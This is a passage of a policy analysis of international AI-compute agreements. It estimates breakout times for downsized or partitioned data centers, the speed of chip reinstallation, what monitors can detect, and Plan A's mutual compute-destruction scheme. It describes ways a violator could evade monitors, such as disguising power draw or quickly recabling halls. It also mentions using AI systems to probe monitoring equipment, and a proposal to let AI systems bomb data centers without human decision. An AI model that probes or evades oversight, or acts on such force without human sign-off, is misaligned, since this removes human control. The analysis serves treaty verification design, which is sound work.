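This gap between serving and training shrinks as halls get larger, because serving traffic grows with the number of chips while the gradients stay the same size. The same figures scaled up to one of Abilene's buildings give about 0.7 gigabits per second for serving, compared with 5 for low-communication training. A limit of 0.7 would make the joint run about seven times slower, which is hardly better for the owner than using one building.

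The owner could compensate by exchanging data less often, though this might make the model worse. In the experiments that Scher and Thiergart review, a 150-million-parameter model did well with 500 steps between exchanges, while a 1.1-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than normal with 125 steps and worse still with 500. A limit this tight would also hinder serving images and video, which need more bandwidth than text.

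Smaller halls would make partition much stronger. If each rack at Abilene were its own hall, the partition would also cut the heavier exchanges inside each copy of the model, and a 2-trillion-parameter model in training would probably not fit into one rack's memory. A few dozen cables would no longer undo the partition. Reconnecting 400,000 accelerators, at one link each and three minutes per link, would take fifty technicians about 17 days, not counting testing.

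## How fast could removed chips be reinstalled?

Reconnecting a partitioned campus takes cables and switches, many of which the owner already has on site. To restore a downsized campus, the owner has to get accelerators, which cost far more and may be in another country or destroyed. Halving Abilene would remove about 200,000 accelerators, in 2,800 racks.

An estimate of reinstallation speed has to start from how fast companies fill new campuses with chips, because no company has publicly removed half the chips from a gigawatt campus and then refilled it.

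### The fastest builds

Finke takes two figures from Epoch AI: about four months for the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far, and 12 months for the fastest planned gigawatt site. Both sites belong to xAI, now called SpaceXAI.

The four-month figure comes from a note in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. xAI reportedly built Colossus 1 in 122 days, after hearing that it would take two years. The dates in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* roughly agree. Work began on April 24, 2024, and the site had about 100,000 H100 chips running by September 2, 131 days later. But xAI was refitting an old Electrolux factory, so the building already had walls and a roof. The computing hardware also needed only 139 megawatts, a sixth of what Abilene's can draw.

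Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reported that xAI expected Colossus 2 to reach one gigawatt, including cooling and other overheads, 12 months after construction began. Other sites were taking up to 3.6 years. According to Epoch AI, land clearing started at the end of February 2025. On April 6, 2026, the site had 490 megawatts of computing hardware, or roughly 640 with overheads. By June 15 it had 946 megawatts, or about 1.2 gigawatts with overheads. It therefore took between 13 and 15.5 months to reach one gigawatt, which is later than xAI expected but still very fast.

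Neither figure is a good estimate for a downsized campus, because both include months of work that its owner has already done.

### Why an emptied hall fills faster

Epoch AI estimates that Building 1 at Abilene took 16 months from land clearing to full operation. Oracle delivered the first racks in June 2025, and the building was full by late September. About 13 of the 16 months therefore went to preparing the site and building the shell, power and cooling systems.

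Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation when it has no better evidence. That covers fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. A hall that has already held racks needs only the rack installation and network connection.

Finished halls are scarce enough that chips sometimes have to wait for them. Ambition Capital's *The Race for the Warm Shell* quotes Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, saying that his problem was a lack of "warm shells" to plug chips into, rather than a lack of chips. A warm shell is a building with power and cooling ready, and downsizing a campus leaves its owner with several.

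The table uses Epoch AI's records to show how fast companies have filled halls so far.

| Site and period | Accelerators added | Time | Pace per day | Time for 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, August to September 2024 | 75,000 | 22 days | 3,400 | 59 days |
| Abilene Building 1, June to September 2025 | 50,000 | About 3 months | 550 | 3 months, filling four buildings at once |
| Colossus 2, April to June 2026 | 220,000 | 70 days | 3,100 | 64 days |
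| Abilene Buildings 5 to 8, May to November 2026 | 200,000 | 162 days | 1,200 | 162 days |

The dates are when Epoch judged the capacity to be running. Crews may have installed some racks before each period began, which would make the true pace slower. But they probably also spent some of the time waiting for deliveries, builders or power, and an owner with 2,800 racks in a warehouse next door would not have to wait for any of these.

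### From the warehouse to the training run

If the chips are in sealed storage on the campus, releasing them means breaking a seal. They don't take up much room. A standard rack covers about half a square meter, so 2,800 racks would cover 1,400 square meters, a fifth of a soccer field, not counting aisles.

Putting the racks back in place is probably the slowest step. If every building follows the plan of Building 2, the four emptied buildings have 16 halls. Suppose crews can install five racks a day in each hall. That makes 80 racks a day, and the last one goes in on day 35. This is 1.7 times the fastest pace in the table, which seems achievable for a crew that has installed the same racks before. (Iran would have needed at least five times its record pace to reinstall its stored centrifuges in 45 days.)

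Each rack uses over 100 kilowatts and would quickly overheat without liquid cooling. Technicians have to connect it to the pipes that carry coolant to metal plates on the chips, then check for leaks. This adds little time if the owner has kept the pipes full. If the agreement required draining them, cleaning and refilling them might take a week or two, but other crews could move racks meanwhile. The electrical supply needs the least work, since it fed the same racks before.

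After reinstalling the chips in each hall, technicians can reconnect its network cables. At the pace assumed for a partitioned campus, fifty technicians would need about eight days to reconnect 200,000 links.

Testing time is harder to estimate. SemiAnalysis' *xAI’s Colossus 2* notes that a data center's GPUs become operational some time after the data center itself does. At Abilene, Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete from above in late March 2026, but Epoch AI thinks they weren't operational until late May. Installing racks may have taken some of that time. Allowing five days to test the last racks is optimistic, and assumes that technicians have tested the others during installation.

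The owner doesn't have to replace every failed part before starting. If 5% of the returned racks don't work, the campus runs at 97.5% of its old capacity, and a 100-day run takes less than three days longer.

Restoring half of Abilene would therefore take about 40 days. It could take as little as three weeks if crews installed ten racks a day in each hall, but it would take two months or more at the pace companies have achieved.

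### Four places the chips could go

**Sealed storage on site** is the 40-day case.

**Storage elsewhere in the country** would make a violation more visible but delay it only slightly. If a truck holds 14 racks, the whole stock is 200 truckloads, and six trucks a day would keep up with the installers. The owner only has to wait for the first trucks to arrive, so a warehouse a long drive away should add at most five days.

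If the chips are in **storage abroad**, the speed of reinstallation depends on whether the host cooperates. If it does, a reasonable guess is that the first racks would reach the halls in two weeks. A rack weighs about 1.4 tonnes, so a large cargo plane with a 100-tonne capacity would need about forty flights to bring back the whole stock. If the host refuses, the owner has to look for replacements, as it would if the chips had been destroyed.

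The obvious custodian is therefore a rival, but a rival has its own interest in the chips, and any other host might too. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* warns that Gulf states hosting American chips might try to seize control of them if AI became important enough. Sending 200,000 accelerators abroad to lengthen one country's breakout time could shorten the host's.

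**Destroying the hardware** would write off about $11 billion of servers and networking, based on Epoch AI's average cost per gigawatt. Restoring capacity would then take as long as getting replacements.

Epoch AI put the total delivered by late 2025 at roughly 15 million H100-equivalents. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch's data, gives a growth rate of 3.3-fold a year. If that growth continued, the total is now about 50 million, and manufacturers added some 35 million in a year, or 95,000 a day. At that rate, the world produces half of Abilene's capacity, about 510,000 H100-equivalents, in less than six days.

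But other customers have already ordered most of that output. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote in May that American AI companies could not get enough chips, and that five technology companies planned to spend almost $700 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure. An ordinary buyer might wait nine months for chips, while a government that could order manufacturers to serve its campus first might start receiving them within two months. Both figures are guesses, and the breakout time estimate depends heavily on them.

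The next table shows the breakout times that result from these delays, for a training run that would take the intact campus 100 days. In each case the owner trains on the remaining chips from the start and adds racks to the run as crews reinstall them. The last column assumes that the agreement removed nine-tenths of the chips, about 5,000 racks, and that crews still install 80 racks a day.

| Fate of the removed chips | Wait before the first racks arrive (estimate) | Breakout time, half removed | Breakout time, nine-tenths removed |
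|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed storage on site | None | 110 days | 131 days |
| Storage elsewhere in the country | 5 days | 113 days | 135 days |
| Storage abroad, host cooperates | 2 weeks | 117 days | 143 days |
| Destroyed, government puts the campus first | 2 months | 140 days | 185 days |
| Destroyed, ordinary place in the queue | 9 months | 200 days | 374 days |
| Destroyed, no replacements | No end | 200 days | 1,000 days |

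If the agreement removes only half the chips, the breakout time is at most 200 days even if the removed chips are never reinstalled, because the remaining half can finish the run alone by then. A run that takes three days with all the chips would take at most six.

The delay also depends on the size of the cut. If the removed chips are stored on site, removing nine-tenths of the chips instead of half roughly triples the delay, from 10 days to 31, because crews have more racks to reinstall and fewer chips are left to train on in the meantime. Drafters who have to choose between a deeper cut and a more distant warehouse should choose the deeper cut.

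Chips from other data centers could also replace destroyed ones, although the rows for destruction assume that replacements come from a factory. A facility cap allows a country any number of sites below the limit. In a dataset of AI supercomputers that Epoch AI compiled up to 2025, the United States owned about 75% of the computing power and China owned 15%. If those shares still hold for the world's 50 million H100-equivalents, half of Abilene's computing power is 1.4% of the American total and about 7% of the Chinese total. A government willing to take chips from its smaller sites could refill the campus almost as quickly as if it were fetching them from a distant warehouse.

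It might also have chips that inspectors never counted. The AI Futures Project's median estimate for a secret program under its proposed US-China deal is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for detection, according to a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, the project's list of open questions. That is almost three times as many as halving Abilene would remove.

Destroying chips at one campus therefore adds a lot of breakout time only if the country is also short of chips everywhere else.

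### Would destruction keep the factories open?

The Brookings author objected to destroying spare centrifuges because Iran would then demand a factory to make replacements. The same objection applies to accelerators, because if the remaining half of the campus has no spares, someone has to make new chips to replace those that fail.

Even a small chip industry could undo the cut. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A guesses that most GPUs break after about five years of use. If that is right and the world froze its stock at 50 million H100-equivalents, factories would have to make 10 million a year to replace those that failed, which is less than a third of the past year's output. At that rate, they could produce half an Abilene's worth in 19 days.

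The objection is therefore right that chip production removes most of the benefit of destroying chips, but storing them still isn't safer. With factories running, a violator can reinstall stored chips in 40 days, while one whose chips were destroyed has to wait for new ones and then do the same installation work.

Storage is the better choice only if it allows the factories to close, which is possible in principle. With half of Abilene's chips in storage, there would be one spare for every chip in use. If chips last five years, that would keep the smaller campus running for about ten years. As the owner used the spares, there would be fewer left to reinstall each year.

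Governments would find it much harder to close chip factories than to close a warehouse, because advanced factories also supply chips for phones and ordinary computers. *Article VI* of the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies lets countries keep making AI chips under monitoring, partly to give them a reason to join. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a plan in which the United States and China jointly control the chip supply. Factories may sell only to licensed customers, and auditors inside the factories check where each chip goes. These controls would make it harder to divert replacement chips to a stripped campus, as long as the auditors are there.

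The commenter who guessed at the five-year lifetime would go much further and have governments destroy many of the existing chips, the factories, the most advanced lithography machines that print the chips, and the equipment for making those machines. He expects that rebuilding all this and training cutting-edge models again would take 10 to 20 years. This is a judgement with no calculation behind it, like the "decade or more" that Scher and colleagues give. Someone replying from the project's side accepts that the idea may be as good as Plan A or better, but points out that a secret stock of 100,000 GPUs would then be worth far more to whoever had it.

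Plan A threatens to destroy a violator's data centers, but Forethought similarly argues that the violator can quickly rebuild if the factories survive.

### Cold storage in Plan A

Plan A also includes stored chips, but for a different purpose. Its deal depends on a threat that Forethought calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States puts nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China puts its own in Canada. The American chips stop working unless China keeps sending them encrypted messages, and the Chinese chips depend on the United States in the same way. If either country cheats, the other can cut off the messages and destroy the sites.

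According to Forethought, countries also keep some chips in "cold storage", which this threat doesn't cover. The stored computing power matches each country's position before the deal, with 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for everyone else. The computing power in use is divided much more evenly, at 35%, 20% and 45% by 2040.

These stored chips are a reserve in case the agreement fails, so their owners would want to be able to reinstall them quickly, while drafters of a facility cap want reinstallation to be slow.

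Because the shares are unequal, equal restoration times don't mean equal risk. If the two countries destroyed each other's working data centers and then brought out their reserves, the American lead over China would grow from about 2:1 to 10:1. Forethought thinks this would make China less willing to carry out its threat. With the shares Epoch AI measured, 75% for the US and 15% for China, the lead would be only 5:1. But those shares are from 2025, and Plan A's deal starts around 2030.

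The reserve would be small compared with the chips in use. Forethought calculates that total computing power in the scenario grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If cold storage holds only what countries had before the deal, it will be about one ten-thousandth of the total by 2040 and will matter mainly if all the other chips are gone.

### Do stored chips go stale?

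Chips don't get slower in storage, though they do fall behind newer chips. Once they are back in their racks, the campus can again do full-scale training, as defined by its old capacity.

ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center* reports Epoch AI's finding that performance per chip in the leading systems improved 1.6-fold a year. At that pace, a new chip is about four times as fast as one stored for three years and about ten times as fast as one stored for five.

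Power may be a fairer basis for comparison, since the supply to an emptied hall is fixed. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at one site doubles every seven months, while the record for power doubles every ten. The ratio of these growth rates suggests that each megawatt supports about 1.4 times as much computing capacity each year as the year before. At that rate, after five years, new chips in the same hall would provide nearly six times the computing capacity of the stored ones.

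If a rival at the frontier keeps buying new chips, an owner who wants to catch up would lose interest in the stored ones after a few years. The stored chips would stay current if the agreement also stops the production of better ones. Old chips also work poorly alongside new ones, so if the owner has upgraded the running half of the campus in the meantime, the returning racks could slow down the whole training run, as the mix of chips at Colossus 1 reportedly does.

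Destroying the removed chips also becomes less effective as chips improve. If replacements made two years later are about 2.6 times as fast, the owner needs about 1,100 racks instead of 2,800 to restore the old capacity, and crews could install them in two weeks. The halls might need new power and cooling connections first.

There is much less evidence on whether storage damages the hardware. The commenter's five-year figure is for chips in use, which heat and cool constantly, so it is weak evidence about chips that are switched off. The more likely threats in a warehouse are damp, corrosion from leftover coolant, and dust in the optical connectors. Dry, sealed storage should limit all three. An owner who hoped to reuse the chips would look after them well and might insist on inspecting them, and the other side's inspectors would have to decide whether to allow that.

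Even if many of the stored racks failed, the breakout time would not change much. If a fifth of them never worked again, a campus that had removed half its racks would return to 90% of its old capacity, and a 100-day run would take about 11 days longer.

### Removing the power and cooling as well

An agreement could also require removing the transformers, generators and chillers that served the removed racks. For half of Abilene, that would mean removing the equipment that supports 412 megawatts of computing hardware, plus cooling and other overheads. The remaining half would still need power, so crews would have to remove individual transformers from the gigawatt substation and leave the rest running.

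gentic.news reports that xAI built a 150-megawatt substation for Colossus 1 in 97 days, and that the normal time is two and a half years. If the normal time applied at Abilene, power would be by far the slowest step, and reinstalling the chips in 40 days would not get the campus running any sooner. The 97 days is the safer basis for an estimate, because an owner who has decided to break an agreement would probably also pay for speed and ignore permits. Abilene would need about four times as much capacity, but crews could install several transformers at once if they had them. Getting the transformers could take much longer than installing them.

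If the missing power returns all at once on day 97, with the stored chips already in their racks, the 100-day run takes 149 days when the agreement removed half the campus and 187 when it removed nine-tenths. Removing chips alone would make it 110 and 131 days. If restoring the power takes the normal two and a half years, the run takes 200 and about 920 days. Removing power equipment could therefore add more breakout time than destroying the chips, at a fraction of the cost.

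An owner could get around this approach by powering and cooling the building in other ways. xAI got Colossus 2 running quickly by installing gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. In early September 2025, several turbines were in place but not fully connected. Six weeks later they looked connected, and the first 110,000 accelerators were running. Unlike a substation, turbines can bring capacity back in stages, which suits an owner who is adding racks to a run.

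Cooling is probably quicker to replace than a substation. As of April 6, 2026, builders at Colossus 2 had only started on an array of dry coolers for the second building. By June 15, Epoch AI counted enough cooling at the site for about 850 megawatts of computing hardware. Epoch also expects that mobile coolers could make up a shortfall there.

In September 2025, the Colossus 1 campus was short of cooling because crews had removed some of its chillers to make way for cooling towers, and a new substation wasn't connected yet. The campus kept running, but Epoch AI estimates that its capacity fell by about a quarter, from 276,000 H100-equivalents to 209,000, and recovered within two months.

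An agreement that removes power and cooling equipment would therefore also have to restrict turbines, mobile coolers and spare transformers on or near the site. All three have legitimate uses at an ordinary data center, and a large company could keep them at another of its campuses until it wanted them.

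## How much warning would other parties get?

If the owner of a half-emptied Abilene starts taking racks out of storage, it needs about 110 days to finish the 100-day run. How much of that time other governments have to respond depends mostly on what their monitors are allowed to see at the site. Published proposals describe the monitoring instruments in some detail but rarely include detection times, so most of the times given here are estimates.

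### What the monitors would see

Most of the tools that Scher and Thiergart propose are ordinary. Inspectors would count the chips in a declared data center and check their identification numbers against a register. They would point their own cameras at the racks and seal equipment that should stay closed. They would also monitor the gates, which has a precedent in the START treaty. Scher and Thiergart think most of this could work within a year, and joint monitoring of the gates within two. They recommend continuous monitoring if an owner might move chips and use them between routine visits.

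At a grandfathered campus that is allowed only to serve customers, the first violation would be starting a new job on the same chips. Cameras would record nothing unusual, but a power meter might, because training and serving draw power in different patterns. A capable state could disguise the pattern, for instance by slowing training by 20%, which would only stretch a 100-day run to about 120 days. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an inspector read the code of an approved job while recording its power draw, then compare later readings with that record. Checking only totals, such as the split between training and serving, is probably not enough, according to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*.

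Job logs would show an undisguised run within hours if someone read them live, and within two weeks if the company reported every two weeks. Monthly visits would give less warning because, as Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project wrote Plan A, points out in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a company has a whole month after an auditor leaves before the next visit. Plan A would instead have companies publish the logs of their research data centers in real time, so that rivals, academics and foreign governments could read them. But it would keep data centers that serve customers private, so monitors of a serving-only campus would need another source of information.

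At a partitioned campus, the best instrument is a meter on the links between halls. It would immediately register ordinary joint training of a very large model, which would send thousands of gigabits per second through those links. Cameras are less useful because technicians are always replacing faulty parts, and one of them could plug in the cables for a training run within two hours. Forty cables may be enough. Numbered seals on the unused sockets would help, because an inspector can check a seal without knowing what the technician was doing. If the halls train together over links that the agreement allows, nobody has to touch a cable, and monitors would have to rely on job logs.

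Chips in sealed storage are easier to watch. A camera or an electronic seal would report an open door within minutes, and inspectors who live on the campus could walk over and look. With a plain seal, inspectors wouldn't discover that the door had been opened until their next visit.

If the racks come by truck, inspectors at the gate can open the trucks. Some deliveries would be legal, since failed chips need replacing. If chips last five years, the running half of Abilene would need about 110 replacements a day, or one and a half racks. A truck that holds 14 racks would arrive every nine days, whereas a breakout would bring six trucks a day.

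Reinstalling half the racks in 35 days would also raise the computing hardware's power draw by about 12 megawatts a day. Customer demand also changes the power draw, so inspectors would compare the same hour on different days. If those readings normally differ by up to 40 megawatts, the rise would stand out after three or four days. The owner could hide the rise by switching off as many racks as it added, but then it would gain no computing power.

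Governments without access to the site would depend on satellites, intelligence about the power grid, and informants. Satellites are good at spotting construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of Colossus in Memphis and a site in the United Arab Emirates with company announcements and found inconsistencies. New gas turbines or chillers beside a stripped campus would probably be visible, but a change in workload would not. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can distinguish AI data centers from other data centers.

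They rate whistleblower programs and staff interviews as likely to be effective. Reinstalling 2,800 racks would probably take hundreds of technicians and drivers, any of whom could talk. Starting a training job could take only a few engineers. An informant can also report a plan before anyone carries it out, which seals and meters can't do.

The table gives estimated times to the first solid evidence. The third column assumes that someone watches the instruments around the clock and that inspectors can enter every hall.

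| First forbidden act | What would notice it first | Resident inspectors and live data (estimate) | No access to the site (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New workload at a grandfathered campus | Job logs, power meters | Hours if undisguised, weeks if disguised | Perhaps not before the run ends |
| Recabling between partitioned halls | Network meters, seals on sockets | 1 day | Perhaps not before the run ends |
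| Breaking a storage seal | Seal alarm, camera | Hours | 2 to 4 weeks, from later power use |
| Truck deliveries | Inspectors at the gate | Hours | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Rise in power use | Meter at the substation | 1 day if the campus was off, 4 if half was running | 2 to 4 weeks |
| New turbines or chillers | Inspectors at the gate, satellites | Hours | 1 to 4 weeks |

This evidence still has to convince other governments. A truckload of undeclared racks is hard to explain away, but the owner can call a suspicious training job a test or a mislabeled experiment, and few people outside the company could judge whether that was true.

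Suppose governments take three days to agree about the racks at the half-emptied campus. Breakout there takes 110 days, so they would have about 107 days of warning. At a serving-only campus, suppose they wait two weeks for the next report and then take two more weeks to agree about the job. They would have about 72 days of warning for a 100-day run, but a three-day run would end weeks before they agreed.

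### Breaking out in the open

All of this assumes that the violator wants to hide. A government could instead announce that it is leaving the agreement, and the other parties would know immediately. If the agreement requires notice and the government gives it, they would know before the first forbidden act.

Finke proposes that members give four months' notice before leaving the agreement. He bases this on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously well behind, gets enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts building a site for them. Members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead of it. He considered building times of four and 12 months and chose the shorter. A four-month notice period falls at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau analyzed in 2010, so roughly seven in ten of them require longer notice.

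Finke bases the four-month notice period on the needs of the departing country, which he argues should not have to wait while an outsider overtakes it. The notice would also give the remaining members time to respond, though he didn't choose it for that purpose. With a training run of 100 days, they would have about 220 days before the model was finished. The departing government could use the notice period to buy spare parts and train crews, unless the agreement forbids that too.

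It could also leave without notice, as North Korea did when it quit its disablement agreement in 2009. Another problem with withdrawal clauses, Finke notes, is that other parties may not accept a withdrawal as valid. The United Nations does not recognize North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

A secret breakout may turn into an open one when the owner bars inspectors from a hall or the cameras stop transmitting. Drafters could shorten the resulting dispute by making any loss of monitoring a breach in itself. Otherwise an owner could blame a power failure or a security scare and gain a few weeks, long enough for a three-day run.

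### What could they do with the time?

The mildest responses are diplomatic. Kokotajlo lists tariffs, extra export controls and exclusion from the next Olympics. Governments can announce these within days, but they only work if the violator gives in. The United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, and Iran's enrichment program kept growing for years. A hundred days is probably too short for sanctions to do more than make the violator poorer.

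Another response is to restart one's own training. This doesn't stop the violator, but it limits what they can gain. If detecting the breach took two weeks and deciding to restart took a month, a rival with an identical campus would finish about six weeks behind. Whether that delay matters depends on what the violator's model can do.

Governments could also stop the chips remotely. Scher and Thiergart describe one method, a license that lets a chip run for a set time, or a set amount of computing, and then needs renewal. The regulator could halt a violator by withholding the next license. If licenses last a month and expire on different days, the average chip would run for another two weeks. With daily licenses, all the chips would stop within a day. But this method needs the tamper-proof locks that are still years away.

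That leaves seizing or bombing the site.

| Response | Time to take effect once decided (estimate) | Effect on the forbidden run |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs, sanctions, diplomatic pressure | Months to years | None unless the violator gives in |
| Restarting one's own training | As long as the violator's own breakout | None, but it narrows the violator's lead |
| Withholding chip licenses | Up to one license period | Stops it if the locks hold |
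| Seizing or destroying the site | Days to weeks | Stops it, at the risk of war |

The time a government needs to make the decision comes on top of these figures, and it could easily be the longest part.

### Mutual assured compute destruction

Plan A is designed to arrange the last two responses in advance, through the mutual assured compute destruction described earlier. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the aim is to return both countries to roughly their pre-deal positions if the deal collapses.

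He recommends using both shutdown codes and foreign sites because each has a weakness. Withholding the codes stops the chips without violence, but politicians may suspect a hidden way around them. The foreign sites are cruder but harder to cheat on, because the rival's troops could march in. The staff would presumably wreck the chips before the troops arrived, which would also put them out of use. Sending in troops would be much less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at Northern Virginia.

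One early reader, Kyle Corbitt, could not imagine Canadian voters allowing Chinese data centers. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi (2026) quotes the objection but doesn't think this would be an especially hard part of the plan if the economics worked out. Kokotajlo isn't attached to Canada and expects some country to volunteer in return for money or influence.

A facility cap raises a more awkward problem, because the threat covers data centers built after the deal and would not cover a grandfathered campus in Texas, which is older and on American soil. Drafters would have to require that the old chips be fitted with locks or moved abroad.

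In a Forethought essay, Tom Davidson identifies three challenges for the scheme. First, the other side has to detect a violation reliably. Second, it has to do so fast enough to interrupt an intelligence explosion. Third, the violator might compromise the monitoring equipment, perhaps by using millions of expert-level AI systems to search it for weaknesses. Davidson suggests that AI systems everywhere should have safeguards that block such work.

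Plan A relies on the public log to warn other parties. Kokotajlo argues that if everyone can read it in real time, someone will notice a dangerous experiment about as fast as anyone could. This is persuasive as long as the log is accurate, but it doesn't answer Davidson's worry about a violator that feeds false data into the system. A different reason for calm, from a commenter on Forethought's essay, is that some research steps, such as an experiment that needs a week to give a result, take the same time however many chips are available.

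Next, the other side has to destroy the data centers in time. Davidson imagines a violator that secretly disables the shutdown codes, disrupts the other side's military and flies in troops to defend the site. He would therefore ban a country's armed forces from the region around its own data centers. A third power also makes the arrangement harder. If only China could reach some of Europe's data centers, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them. Kokotajlo concedes that talks over who may destroy what would be complicated and might fail.

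Davidson worries most about whether the other side would choose to punish a violation. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that strikes first expects a strike in return. Here, the same fear would hold back the country meant to do the punishing, since it would lose its own data centers as well. It would also have to destroy chip factories and AI-run industry, which by then might be most of both economies, and the violator might still have a copy of its best model elsewhere.

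Kokotajlo agrees that the cost of destruction is huge and says it should be, because otherwise countries would threaten it over ordinary trade disputes. He expects them to use it only against something they fear even more, and to handle lesser violations with normal diplomacy. He also accepts that a new president might push ahead with superintelligence based on a plausible safety argument, and that other countries might then be too unsure to act. He replies that this would still be better than having no deal, because everyone would have had several more years to study the risks. His greatest fear is that regulators approve something dangerous by mistake.

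Davidson proposes letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centers when they detect a violation, without waiting for people to decide. This would avoid the hesitation but also remove the human check on false alarms. Seals break by accident and power readings jump for innocent reasons, so a system that watched thousands of sites would have many alarms to judge.

With a breakout time of 100 days or more, the first two challenges become much easier, because a delay of several days no longer decides the outcome. The third remains and may get worse. A government with three months to respond can always wait another week for better evidence. A single oversized training run is also less frightening than an intelligence explosion, so few leaders would wreck their own data centers over it.

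### Chips that nobody declared

Plan A's estimates allow a rough test of the objection that seals and meters at declared campuses are irrelevant because a serious violator would use chips that inspectors have never seen.

Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project expects to trace 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centers too large to hide, and sales records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC lead to most of the rest. Kokotajlo thinks about 99% of the computing power useful for AI progress is in large data centers. In an analysis quoted in a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, the project estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This 80% confidence interval assumes that China starts a year before the deal and that the United States carries out its policies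 competently.

These estimates are for a deal that does not exist, and the evidence on smuggling is poor. Epoch AI, which has studied the flow of restricted chips into China, says it is uncertain how much smuggling goes undetected.

If the world has 50 million H100-equivalents, the untraced 1.5% comes to 750,000, or nearly three-quarters of Abilene. A government that held all of them could finish the 100-day run in about 136 days. Across the Chinese range, the run would take between about 146 days and five and a half years. The skeptic is therefore right about any single campus. A successful diversion could give a violator nearly three-quarters of Abilene's computing power, and other parties might get no warning.

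Declared chips outnumber hidden ones by about 66 to one, so a government that broke out openly with many of its declared sites would have far more computing power than any secret project. Kokotajlo argues that if a secret group with 100,000 GPUs could reach superintelligence in two years, the large companies could get there in a few months, so anyone who fears the secret group should fear the open projects more. The AI Futures Project calculates that the hidden 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion.

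That argument works for Plan A, in which the legal projects keep advancing and stay ahead of the secret one. It is weaker for an agreement that stops everyone from advancing. If nobody is allowed to do a 100-day run, a hidden stock that can complete one in five months puts its owner ahead.

Ordinary computers are a much smaller worry, because no government could secretly link together enough of them to train a frontier model. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites Plan A's estimate that training one such model would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers.

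Hiding 750,000 H100-equivalents would also be difficult. At Abilene's efficiency, they would need about 600 megawatts before cooling, three-quarters of what San Diego draws. Kokotajlo's team placed its imagined secret Chinese project underneath a hydroelectric power station. Scher and Thiergart think that searching for secret data centers might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips, but they would not rely on it. A violator with chips like Abilene's could divide them among six sites near that size, and might be able to combine the sites using low-communication training. Scher and Thiergart would rather track each chip from the factory, since fewer than 20 plants make the advanced ones. Tracking works well for new chips but poorly for those already sold.

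A violator can combine the two routes. Suppose it trains a model for 200 days on 100,000 hidden H100-equivalents, about a tenth of Abilene's capacity, which completes 20 days' worth of the campus's work. It then moves the partly trained model to a grandfathered campus of Abilene's size and continues there. Inspectors who noticed on the first day of training at the campus would believe they had 100 days to respond, but would have only 80.

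## Does the warning shrink as the agreement ages?

The breakout times so far describe an agreement on the day it starts, with today's chips, training methods and installation crews. Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades, and most of what would change in that time makes breakout faster. Factories keep making chips, so a violator can find replacements more easily. Newer chips do more work per megawatt, so a cap written in megawatts allows more computing. Crews get faster with practice, as Iran's did with centrifuges. The largest effect comes from developers learning to train an equally good model with less computing power. Ageing hardware and the loss of skilled staff make breakout slower.

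### What a threefold gain does to a 100-day run

The 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues assumes that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run that takes an intact campus 100 days at signing would take 33 days a year later and 11 days the year after.

In the main example, the agreement left the owner with a tenth of the campus, restoring the rest took 60 days, and breakout at signing took 127 days. With the shorter runs, breakout takes 60 days one year after signing and 32 days after two. An owner who leaves the cap in place and trains on the remaining tenth needs 1,000 days at signing, 333 after one year and 111 after two. If the agreement limits only the size of a site, that 111-day run is legal, and it takes less time than the illegal 127-day breakout did at signing.

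The table applies the same gain to several of the arrangements already described, with their restoration times unchanged. All figures are estimated breakout times in days.

| Arrangement | At signing | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfathered, serving only, in one shared cluster | 100.5 | 34 | 12 |
| Partitioned, halls training together at 80% efficiency | 125 | 42 | 14 |
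| Half the chips removed, stored on site | 110 | 43 | 18 |
| Nine-tenths removed, stored on site | 131 | 64 | 34 |
| Nine-tenths destroyed, nine-month wait for new ones | 374 | 294 | 111 |
| Nine-tenths destroyed, no replacements | 1,000 | 333 | 111 |

Grandfathering and partition lose the largest share of their breakout time, almost nine-tenths in two years, because nearly all of that time came from the length of the run, and the run gets shorter. Downsizing loses a somewhat smaller share because crews still have to move the racks.

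Warning time shrinks proportionally faster than breakout time because faster training doesn't make inspectors and governments respond faster. If other parties need four weeks to see a report and agree on what it means, the serving-only campus leaves 72.5 days of warning at signing and about six after a year. After two years, the training run ends more than two weeks before they agree. At the half-emptied campus, where they are assumed to need only three days, the warning falls from 107 days at signing to 40 after one year and 15 after two.

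Partition also becomes less effective each year, because research on low-communication training reduces the need for the links that partition removes. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, rates advances of this kind as difficult to reverse.

### Is threefold the right rate?

Barnett reports that published estimates of the yearly gain range from threefold to 60-fold. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a newer estimate of about sixfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates a severalfold yearly gain, possibly tenfold or more, but warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten.

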